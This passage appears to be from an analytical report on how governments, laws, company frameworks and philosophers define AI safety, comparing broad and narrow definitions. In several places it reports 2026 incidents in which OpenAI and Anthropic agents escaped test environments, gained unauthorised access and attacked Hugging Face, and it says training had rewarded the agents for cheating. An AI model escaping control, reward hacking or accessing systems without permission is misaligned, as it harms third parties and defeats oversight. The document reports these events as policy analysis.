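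In the same press release, Kyle says the institute's work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the decision risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether anyone else in government would take them on.

Both men were partly right. The government explicitly dropped bias, but the AI Security Institute still works on much more than the word "security" suggests. The six priorities it currently lists include systems that act without meaningful human oversight, AI that manipulates people, and risks from the way widely used AI interacts with the economy and society. The institute might have a place for an economist who studies how AI could destabilise labour markets, but probably not for a researcher who audits hiring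 software for racial bias.

The American change was larger. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to the consortium had dropped "AI safety", "AI fairness" and work on labelling synthetic content, and asked for less "ideological bias" in models. In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives as his reason that, for too long, people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

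A focus on "demonstrable" risks favours threats from known weapons over those that rest on arguments. Testers can measure whether a model helps a chemist make a nerve agent, but nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of human control before it happens. Lutnick's list is not exhaustive, though, and in July 2026 the centre still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano.

Lutnick also told the centre to compare American models with those of rival countries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. CAISI could therefore be concerned with a model because it was Chinese, even if it worked as its developers intended.

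In late September 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. By November the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, at least until officials propose another. For now, the official term covers programs that rank job applicants, although researchers use it for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities.

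### Money, staff and publication

The institutes' capabilities matter more than their names. CAISI's budget did not shrink with its remit. It received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need close to $100 million.

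Estimates of the British institute's funding advantage vary. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American level, or just under $60 million, and British staff at more than three times the American number. Neither institute can give companies orders, but when OpenAI and Anthropic listed the weaknesses that outside testers had found in some of their 2026 models, they credited several to the British institute and none to the American one.

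The Trump administration has also limited what the American centre can tell the public. In June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It had not resumed by November. Governments often have good reasons for keeping security findings secret, since a detailed report on how a model can attack a power grid might help an attacker. But secrecy also stops outside researchers from checking the work. Treating AI risk as a security matter can therefore change who sees the evidence, as well as which harms officials study.

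The White House has relied on voluntary promises instead of a federal law. In September 2026 Trump and technology executives including Dario Amodei signed an accord they called "morally binding". Companies promised internal monitoring, outside assessments and board committees to act on the results. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unauthorised access to technical systems. The first three match Lutnick's list, and the fourth covers what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done that summer.

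### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared assessment of the evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Both full editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the contents of those categories have changed.

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. The 2026 edition has none of these sections because it covers only emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its section on malicious use covers AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The section on malfunctions covers unreliable systems and loss of control. The section on systemic risks covers only effects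 on the labour market and on human autonomy, such as people losing the habit of thinking critically when they rely on AI.

The report has therefore become narrower, but it isn't only about extinction, since it still covers scam messages and unemployment. It leaves out bias, even though there is better evidence for bias than for many of the risks it includes. The table compares the report with the other texts and bodies.

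| Text or body | Dangers it covers | Left out or left to others | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control at the frontier | Bias, automation, most misinformation | A declaration without legal force |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | Emerging risks and known impacts, including discrimination | Little, in principle | Voluntary tests; $10 million a year |
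| UK AI Security Institute, since 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, autonomous systems, manipulation, effects on society | Bias, freedom of speech | Voluntary tests; roughly $60–80 million a year |
| CAISI, since 2025 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; foreign models | Fairness, labelling of synthetic content | Voluntary tests; $10 million a year |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Misuse, malfunctions, jobs, human autonomy | Bias, privacy, copyright, environment | Evidence for governments |
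| White House accord, 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unauthorised access | Bias, job losses | Voluntary promises |

### The EU's first route: high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, creates legal duties. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It also sets strict rules to address harms that could arise from what people use a system for or from how capable the underlying model is.

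Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. A lawyer would work through the first route roughly as follows:

1. Is the use on the list? The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if people use it in listed areas. These include employment, education, credit, essential public services, policing, migration and the courts. Ranking applicants is on the list.
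2. Does an exception apply? A program that only does a narrow clerical task, such as sorting applications by date, can escape. A program that profiles people cannot, so this one remains high-risk.
3. What must the developer do? It has to manage risks throughout the program's life, check its training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible, and show that the program is accurate and secure before selling it.
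4. What must the employer do? It has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program, and tell applicants that it is using AI.

The Act imposes the same duties for a small machine-learning model that ranks applicants as for one built on a frontier model, though a simple formula could fall outside the Act because it is not AI. The Act's list also includes public authorities' decisions about access to healthcare, so it could cover a European public hospital that used a program like the one Obermeyer and colleagues audited.

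These rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027. Europe's strictest rules on present harms will therefore take effect after its rules on frontier models.

### The second route: systemic risk

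The second route applies to general-purpose models, whatever their customers use them for, if they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the law can still cover some highly capable models that need less computing power than expected.

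To meet the definition, the risk must also be specific to these high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the model. The possible harms include damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

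A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

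Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code lists many possibilities, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to mental health, environmental harm and concentration of power. The boundary is least clear here because the company makes the first judgement about whether a risk is serious and widespread enough to be systemic. A company can't decide that cyberattacks are irrelevant to its model, but if it decides that discrimination by the model isn't a systemic risk, the Commission would have to notice the omission and challenge it.

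Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million.

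The first major test concerns the summer's agent incidents. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

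The companies could argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. An unnamed Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not cover the testing phase, but do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

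Parts of the Act support this reading. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. But the Act describes real-world testing as a trial to gather data on a system's intended use, and neither company meant to test its agents on other people's servers. If the companies won this argument, the EU's rules on loss of control would not apply to the laboratories where loss of control may be most likely to start.

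### A narrow test in Anthropic's draft bill

The United States still has no federal law of this kind. On 16 October 2026 Politico published details of a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if three conditions were met, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*:

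- The danger is foreseeable and imminent.
- It could do more than $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Independent evaluators would examine the companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could stop a company from developing or using it.

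Most of the harms in earlier sections would fail this test. A biased hospital program could injure far more than 50 people, and mass unemployment could cost many times $1 billion, but neither harm comes from one of the three causes. The attack on Hugging Face had a listed cause but did far too little damage. Gradual disempowerment might be worse than all of these, but it might never be imminent.

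The test applies only to the power to block models. The bill would also require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could then lose some of their own protections in exchange for a federal power that officials could rarely use.

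Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier companies had. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic's thresholds are high and that the company would be regulating itself along with its rivals.

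Anthropic replied that the bill follows a framework the company had already published, and that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The company had argued in June that states should keep their full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

A narrow test is defensible when the remedy is so severe. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, a decision Transformer attributes to a struggle for influence around the president. A judge and a short list of causes would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. The requirement that danger be imminent is harder to defend. If a model can copy itself to other computers, a court that waits until the model is about to do so may have only hours to act. A test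 of whether the harm would be reversible would allow earlier action without lengthening the list of causes.

### What company frameworks track

Companies drew their own boundaries before any of these laws applied. At the Seoul summit, 16 of them promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from frontier models, but each could decide which risks were severe and where to set its thresholds. The 2025 versions are useful to compare, although Anthropic has since revised its policy and OpenAI began rewriting its own after the Hugging Face attack.

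| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Watched, without a formal threshold | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that undermines human control | Under study | Covered once models can do much AI research | Exploratory thresholds |
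| Large-scale manipulation | Usage policy | Usage policy | Tracked |
| Fraud and discrimination | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy |
| Job losses | Neither | Neither | Neither |

OpenAI explained its choices most fully. It tracked a danger only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher threshold than the one in Anthropic's bill. Discrimination in hiring fails the "net new" test because it existed before AI, and an increase in fraud would usually fail for the same reason. The criteria therefore exclude most existing problems that AI makes worse, even very large ones.

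Under a framework, the company tests its own model and may have to delay a release. A usage policy instead sets out what customers may not do, and the company enforces it afterwards, mostly by blocking requests or closing accounts. Such a policy suits fraud, where the customer is usually at fault. It is less suited to a model that gives women worse career advice, because a customer who asks for advice has not broken any rule. The company would have to find the bias through its own tests.

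Usage policies can still be strict. OpenAI prohibits customers from automating important decisions about employment, credit, housing or medical care without human review, and its list closely resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses. Anthropic also asks for human review in several sensitive fields. But the EU can inspect and fine companies, while a customer who breaks a usage policy mainly risks losing access to one supplier.

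The law can require a company to assess risks that its own safety framework leaves out. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but in 2025 the company dropped the category and left the problem to its usage policy and its rules for how models should behave. The EU's code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it must still assess that risk in Europe.

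## Arguments for a broad and for a narrow definition

Governments and companies define AI safety to suit their powers, budgets and customers. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini asked which definition would be best if people could choose it freely, and they argue for a broad one.

Suppose a bank decides who gets a loan using a machine-learning model trained on its past decisions. The model rejects 30% of reliable borrowers from a mostly Black district but only 10% of reliable borrowers from elsewhere. It has never broken down and threatens nobody's life. Whether fixing it counts as AI safety depends on how broadly the term is defined.

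### Three conceptions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions:

- The Safety Conception: research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI.
- The Catastrophic Conception: the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.
- The Engineering Conception: research belongs to the field if it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

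Many researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they often act on a narrower one. A conference organiser might agree that AI safety covers every kind of harm and still reject a paper on biased lending decisions as off-topic. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which is the definition people believe they use, from the operative concept, which is the one that guides their decisions.

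Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method of deciding what a term should mean based on what people need it for. They want a definition of AI safety that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and helps reduce the harm AI causes.

### Does the definition unify the field?

One AI safety researcher may write philosophy about whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, while another trains a program to detect unusual inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the aim of reducing harm from AI unites them.

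The Catastrophic Conception does this job less well, they argue, because most technical work uses existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. For example, a language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A definition that included one and excluded the other would separate two effects of a single cause. The Engineering Conception would leave out philosophical work on power-seeking and proposals to license models by the computing power used in training. A definition broader than the Safety Conception would include projects that do not aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what they would have in common with the rest.

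A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could reply that a field's purpose is distinct from the material it studies. Cancer researchers study mice to help human patients, and researchers might likewise study today's models to learn how to control later ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this reply requires the extra premise that lessons from present systems will carry over. Two teams could run the same experiment, but only the team already worried about catastrophe would add a paragraph stating that premise, so only its paper would count as AI safety.

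Their own definition has a similar weakness, because it also depends on a project's aims. An engineer who makes the loan model more accurate to increase the bank's profits may help as many rejected borrowers as a colleague who set out to help them, but under this definition only the colleague would be doing AI safety research.

### Would it reduce harm?

For the practical test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three versions of the research community. In the Safe Scenario, funders rank projects only by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and politicians choose advisers by their knowledge of how to prevent harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only work on catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the Engineering Scenario, work on any harm counts, but only if it uses engineering methods. The Catastrophic and Engineering Scenarios automatically give some useful projects low priority,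 so Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect both to prevent less harm than the Safe Scenario.

The argument resembles a simple fact about choosing from a list. Let *h(x)* be the harm that project *x* would prevent. Let *A* be the list of all projects that aim to reduce harm from AI, and let *C* be the shorter list of those aimed at catastrophes. Every project in *C* is also in *A*, so

*largest h(x) in A ≥ largest h(x) in C*

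Narrowing the definition of AI safety removes options from consideration, so it can't improve the best option available. But a definition only determines which options are considered, and people may still choose badly among them. For example, a foundation could adopt the Safety Conception and then rank proposals by how famous their authors are.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that their definition would take resources away from work on catastrophic risks. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first in the Safe Scenario if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect that it does not, in which case they think the Catastrophic Scenario would be more dangerous than the Safe Scenario.

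This reply assumes that funders can judge merit, but merit is hardest to judge for the largest risks. In the earlier example of a foundation with $1 billion, plausible guesses for the benefit of preventing extinction range from 3,200 to 32 million years of life.

Restricting a fund to one kind of risk can prevent more harm if a committee choosing among all kinds would misjudge the projects. Suppose, with invented scores, that an audit of loan models would prevent 40 units of harm and a project on controlling advanced AI would prevent 100. The committee scores the audit correctly, but because nobody can measure the control project's value, it scores that project at 30 and funds the audit. A fund reserved for catastrophic risks would have prevented 60 more units of harm. If the control project were worth only 10 and an enthusiastic committee scored it at 60, a fund reserved for present harms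 would have done better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work on existing systems is much easier to assess, which is a reason to expect cautious committees to favour it.

### The division of labour

People may also get more done if they specialise, which favours a narrow definition. Albergotti (2024) argued in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that no agency, organisation or profession can deal with every effect of AI. He thought the people who guard against biological weapons probably should not also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of the pictures chatbots make.

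Suppose ten researchers each spend 40% of their time reading if they follow work on both bias and loss of control, but 20% if they follow only one. Following both leaves the equivalent of six full-time researchers for their own projects, while specializing leaves eight, a third more.

Medicine gets this benefit without splitting into separate professions, since heart surgeons and dermatologists are both doctors. AI safety could have specialities too. However, besides wanting a shared label, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name.

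Supporters of a broad definition expect closer contact between research fields to produce better ideas. People who study toxic language could learn from research on how models work internally, and people who study deception by AI could learn from research on misinformation. Nobody has measured whether these gains would exceed the time lost to extra reading. Merging teams also does not guarantee that work on both subjects will continue. Britain's AI Security Institute began by testing for bias as well as dangerous capabilities, and later dropped the work on bias.

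### What the broad definition leaves out

Some research on the ethics of AI does not aim to reduce harm, so it falls outside even the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give several examples:

- who may legitimately use AI to exercise power over other people
- transparency, if people value it for its own sake
- ways for people to understand and challenge a decision about them
- justice for those whom AI has already harmed
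- uses of AI that help people flourish, such as new forms of political representation

A borrower wrongly rejected by a bank may want an explanation, a second decision and compensation. Research on how to provide these is outside AI safety unless it also aims to prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that AI safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and measurable. Philosophers who ask what fair lending means, or whether it can be quantified, are therefore often working outside the field too.

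Some critics see this as a reason not to build policy around safety at all. In a speech in November 2023, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions. Chen (2023) noted in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that even this speech based policy on "safe AI". A legislator who asks only whether the loan model is safe may never ask whether a bank should be allowed to use such a model without its customers' agreement.

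### The case for separate names

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, told Albergotti that the work of stopping AI from killing everyone needs a different name from the work of making banks' AI lend fairly. He said "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, also wanted people to be precise, and said anyone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

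Precise names help when two problems need different skills. A statistician can find bias in a loan model by comparing rejection rates, but cannot use them to tell whether a model would resist being switched off. Still, different problems can share a broad name. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described disinformation, bias in public services, cyberattacks and access to biochemical weapons as "security and safety challenges" that all require different solutions.

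Yudkowsky also said that most people who work on AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk, and he suspected that they were broadening the term to kill efforts against it. He offered no evidence for this. But Alondra Nelson, the sociologist who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that the early work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition, and that Britain had tried to narrow it. The history of the term partly supports both of them, so it does not show that either side is acting in bad faith.

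### The fear of politicisation

Albergotti reported that people in the industry also worried that a broad definition could lead conservatives to see all AI safety as "woke AI". In March 2024, advisers to the White House held a panel discussion on what AI safety should include, and one person who attended feared that a broad definition would combine political subjects, such as content moderation, with less divisive ones, such as biological weapons. Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and some advocates thought that such incidents hurt the whole safety movement.

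Later events partly supported this argument. In 2025 the Trump administration removed fairness from the work of its AI institute and "safety" from the institute's name, but the institute kept testing for risks involving cyberattacks and weapons. Work on catastrophic misuse therefore continued there, even though it had been associated with work on bias.

A narrow definition does not keep politics out either. Texas Public Radio reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is the movement most closely associated with existential risk. Nelson also pointed out that some broader concerns, including teenagers' mental health and fraud against older people, have support in both American parties. Raising them may be politically safer than warning about the end of humanity.

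People can also give "safety" their own political meaning. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) notes that someone who thinks censorship is more dangerous than hate speech can present an approach based on that belief as safety.

### Tasioulas and the many values

John Tasioulas complained that the Bletchley declaration stretched safety to cover almost every value, and critics of a broad definition often quote him. But his full comment to the University of Oxford does not support a narrow definition, because he hoped the stretching was a tacit admission that the "existential risk" framing had been "unduly restrictive if not also deeply misleading".

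Tasioulas's later work, *To the shoemakers and the ship builders* (2025), explains how he can reject both. He argues that human wellbeing and morality involve many values that cannot be reduced to one. He therefore doubts that any "master-concept", whether safety, trustworthiness or human rights, could be the key to the ethics of AI. On this view, the biased loan model matters because it is unjust, and calling it unsafe adds nothing and may hide what is wrong with it.

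This is a good reason not to treat safety as the whole of AI ethics. It is a weaker objection to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view, because they also exclude justice for its own sake from AI safety. But they would include efforts to prevent a wrongly refused loan, since it is a harm as well as an injustice.

### The case for a broad definition

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about AI safety, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that this means studying AI's risks within the wider social systems the technology belongs to. For the loan model, researchers would examine the data, the code, how loan officers use the scores, and why the district received fewer loans in the past.

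Lazar and Nelson's argument is about methods as well as which harms to include. They say that only a sociotechnical approach can limit both the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. A researcher who cared only about extinction could agree, because whether a company releases a dangerous model depends partly on its managers, investors and rivals.

Writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute just before the Bletchley summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) warned in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system from international governance. They also objected to organising policy around frontier models, because there was no agreed way to decide which models were at the frontier, the frontier keeps moving, and an older system can do unexpected harm in a new setting. They thought people should ask "safety for whom,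 and from what?", since deepfake pornography mostly harms women, while poor working conditions in AI's supply chain mostly harm low-income workers in poorer countries.

They compared AI with medicines, air travel and food, where safety measures maintain public trust and protect things people value. One of their examples, whether food will stay affordable, stretches the comparison, because people do not usually call expensive food unsafe. The aviation example is stronger, because passengers want to know that planes will not crash, and accident investigators look at training and management as well as the engine.

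Davies and Birtwistle also argued that a broad definition need not take attention away from severe risks, because testing before release, holding companies accountable and involving the public would help with many dangers at once. That is true of rules and inspectors, but at a two-day summit, time spent on other topics leaves less for severe risks. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute told the University of Oxford that the summit's narrow definition meant "effectively" ignoring a decade of research on harms from existing AI and how to reduce them.

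The Edinburgh Futures Institute also appeals to existing knowledge, arguing that no safety-critical field has ever managed a technology's risks in advance by discarding what people already knew. This supports consulting more kinds of expert, though a narrowly defined field could do that too.

### Learning from aviation

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues for a broad definition, based on Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar's review of 383 safety papers. About two-thirds of those papers proposed or tested a practical way to reduce a risk. Kasirzadeh wants AI to be treated as the newest branch of system safety, alongside aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Legislators could then deal with failures they can observe, such as a car that breaks the speed limit, without first agreeing on the probability of extinction. Companies would have to meet measurable standards instead of making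 promises about doomsday.

Her proposals include a confidential database of near misses, like the one pilots use, and expert panels that audit models and try to reproduce companies' claims. If several banks reported that they had nearly deployed loan models with the same bias, other banks could check their own models for it before lending.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that present-day fixes will not work on superintelligent AI by comparing them to aircraft inspections, which improved over decades as engineers learned from failures. Engineers could do this because the rest of aviation survived each crash. The comparison is persuasive for harms that happen often and leave people able to respond, but it applies to a permanent loss of control only if smaller failures give enough warning.

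She also argues that talk of extinction, which some people value for attracting attention and money, becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or damages public trust. She accepts existential risk as a legitimate subject within AI safety, but does not want extinction by superintelligent AI to be treated as the only or most urgent reason for policy.

Some engineers would go further and leave extinction out. In WIRED's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), one expert says true safety engineers do not engage with this danger because there are "no numbers to back it". But *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure to add systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination, to the physical harms that system safety has traditionally tried to reduce. An "engineering" definition could therefore include the loan model and exclude extinction,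 or exclude both.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means using the language of safety to make a company look more responsible than it is. Each side says the other's definition encourages it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that, under the Catastrophic Conception, a developer could talk about safety and publish research on future superintelligence while still resisting effective rules. Similarly, under the Engineering Conception, a company could fund technical tests while ignoring social research that is just as important for safety.

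A broad definition can make it easier to pass off general improvements in a model as progress on safety, the practice that Fearnley and Habli warn about. Suppose a new model makes 20% fewer mistakes about chemistry. A student who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix will get better advice, but so will someone trying to make a poison. If "safety" covers every useful property, the company can report the benefit to the student as progress on safety and leave out the help to the poisoner.

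Fearnley and Habli see some value in keeping safety separate from ethics and governance, even if the division is imperfect. The division can help people decide who is responsible for preventing a harm and which tests to use. A company could still mislead people under a broad or a narrow definition, but this would be harder if it had to name the harm, publish the test and show that the score did not rise merely because the model had become more capable.

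### Safety as a boundary object

The disagreement may be useful. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different communities can share but understand differently. Sociologists first used the term for things such as museum specimens, which amateur collectors and professional zoologists could both work with for different reasons.

Wang compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treats discrimination as a safety problem. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, was mainly meant to prevent mass casualties and very large financial losses. The loan model would be unsafe under the blueprint but of no concern under the bill. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "safe" broadly enough to include civil rights, disruption to jobs and biological threats, so people with very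 different worries could support it.

Tasioulas suggested one possible reason for the Bletchley declaration's breadth: politicians wanted a fairly neutral idea that different factions could unite around.

Wang gives an example of the harm a vague definition can do. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China mostly because the two countries are competitors, but the restrictions can also be presented as AI safety because they limit who can build frontier models. Greater hostility between the two countries might increase existential risk as much as reduce it, and people may not notice that trade-off when everyone calls the policy "safety". Wang wants the meaning of the word to stay open to public argument so that nobody can use it to end a debate.

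A shared term can help people start working together, but inspectors can't use it to decide which models to examine. Groups can also agree on policies without agreeing on the term. The *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within years, disagree fundamentally with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters' AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, with results that would overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. Yet members of both camps endorsed several of the same measures in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). They would keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself, require developers to be open and undergo independent audits, and prevent AI from improving itself without monitoring.

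### AI as an amplifier

In a 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor question whether many of these dangers are "AI safety" problems. They think AI amplifies existing systemic risks. They argue that if AI helps someone create a disease, the world needs better defences against disease, and they object to treating this as a problem for methods such as alignment.

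Narayanan and Kapoor credit the AI safety and effective altruism communities with seeing how badly governments prepare for catastrophes. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy, or roughly $4 trillion. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries $1–2 per person a year. Even at $2 for everyone on Earth, the total would be about $16 billion a year, so preparation would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every 250 years, even without counting the deaths. Yet governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 expert panels had made since 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main reason is that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparing.

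Narayanan and Kapoor consider cybersecurity even less prepared, because its experts have no tradition of modelling catastrophes. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not cover severe cyberattacks backed by states. They therefore think that Dario Amodei's warning about swarms of agents "taking over the entire internet" deserves study, although they find it somewhat exaggerated.

They disagree with the safety movement about extinction. They consider the warnings sincere but wrong and counterproductive, and write that most people assume those who warn of extinction are either right or insincere. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a similar view of the dangers, arguing that new risks usually look much like old ones and that plausible remedies are less sweeping than either side in the debate believes.

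The amplifier view has a practical advantage, because vaccines and secure software are useful no matter how fast AI improves. It is less convincing when the AI system itself is the source of the danger. Better security might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, but it would not have changed the training that rewarded them for cheating. And if AI gave a hundred times as many people the skill to attack, restricting a few models might cost less than protecting every possible target.

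It is hard to establish whether warnings of extinction are counterproductive. In September 2026, the month Coxon resigned, Trump and AI executives signed an accord on cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously. The Defense Department's slogan shows that the same publicity could also provoke hostility. Neither the accord nor the slogan shows what the government would have done if Coxon had warned only about hacking.

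### Who would fix the loan model?

Yudkowsky chose fair lending as his own example. The other answers in the table follow from each position's general argument.

| Position | Is the biased loan model an AI safety problem? | Who would work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Yes | Safety and fairness researchers, preferably together |
| Catastrophic Conception | No | AI ethics researchers and bank regulators |
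| Engineering Conception | Only as far as engineering methods apply | Safety engineers, with lawyers and historians in other fields |
| Yudkowsky and Aguirre | No, it should have its own name | Specialists in fair lending |
| Tasioulas | It is better described as an injustice | Ethicists, lawyers and the public, as well as engineers |
| Lazar and Nelson | Yes | Engineers and social scientists who study the bank |
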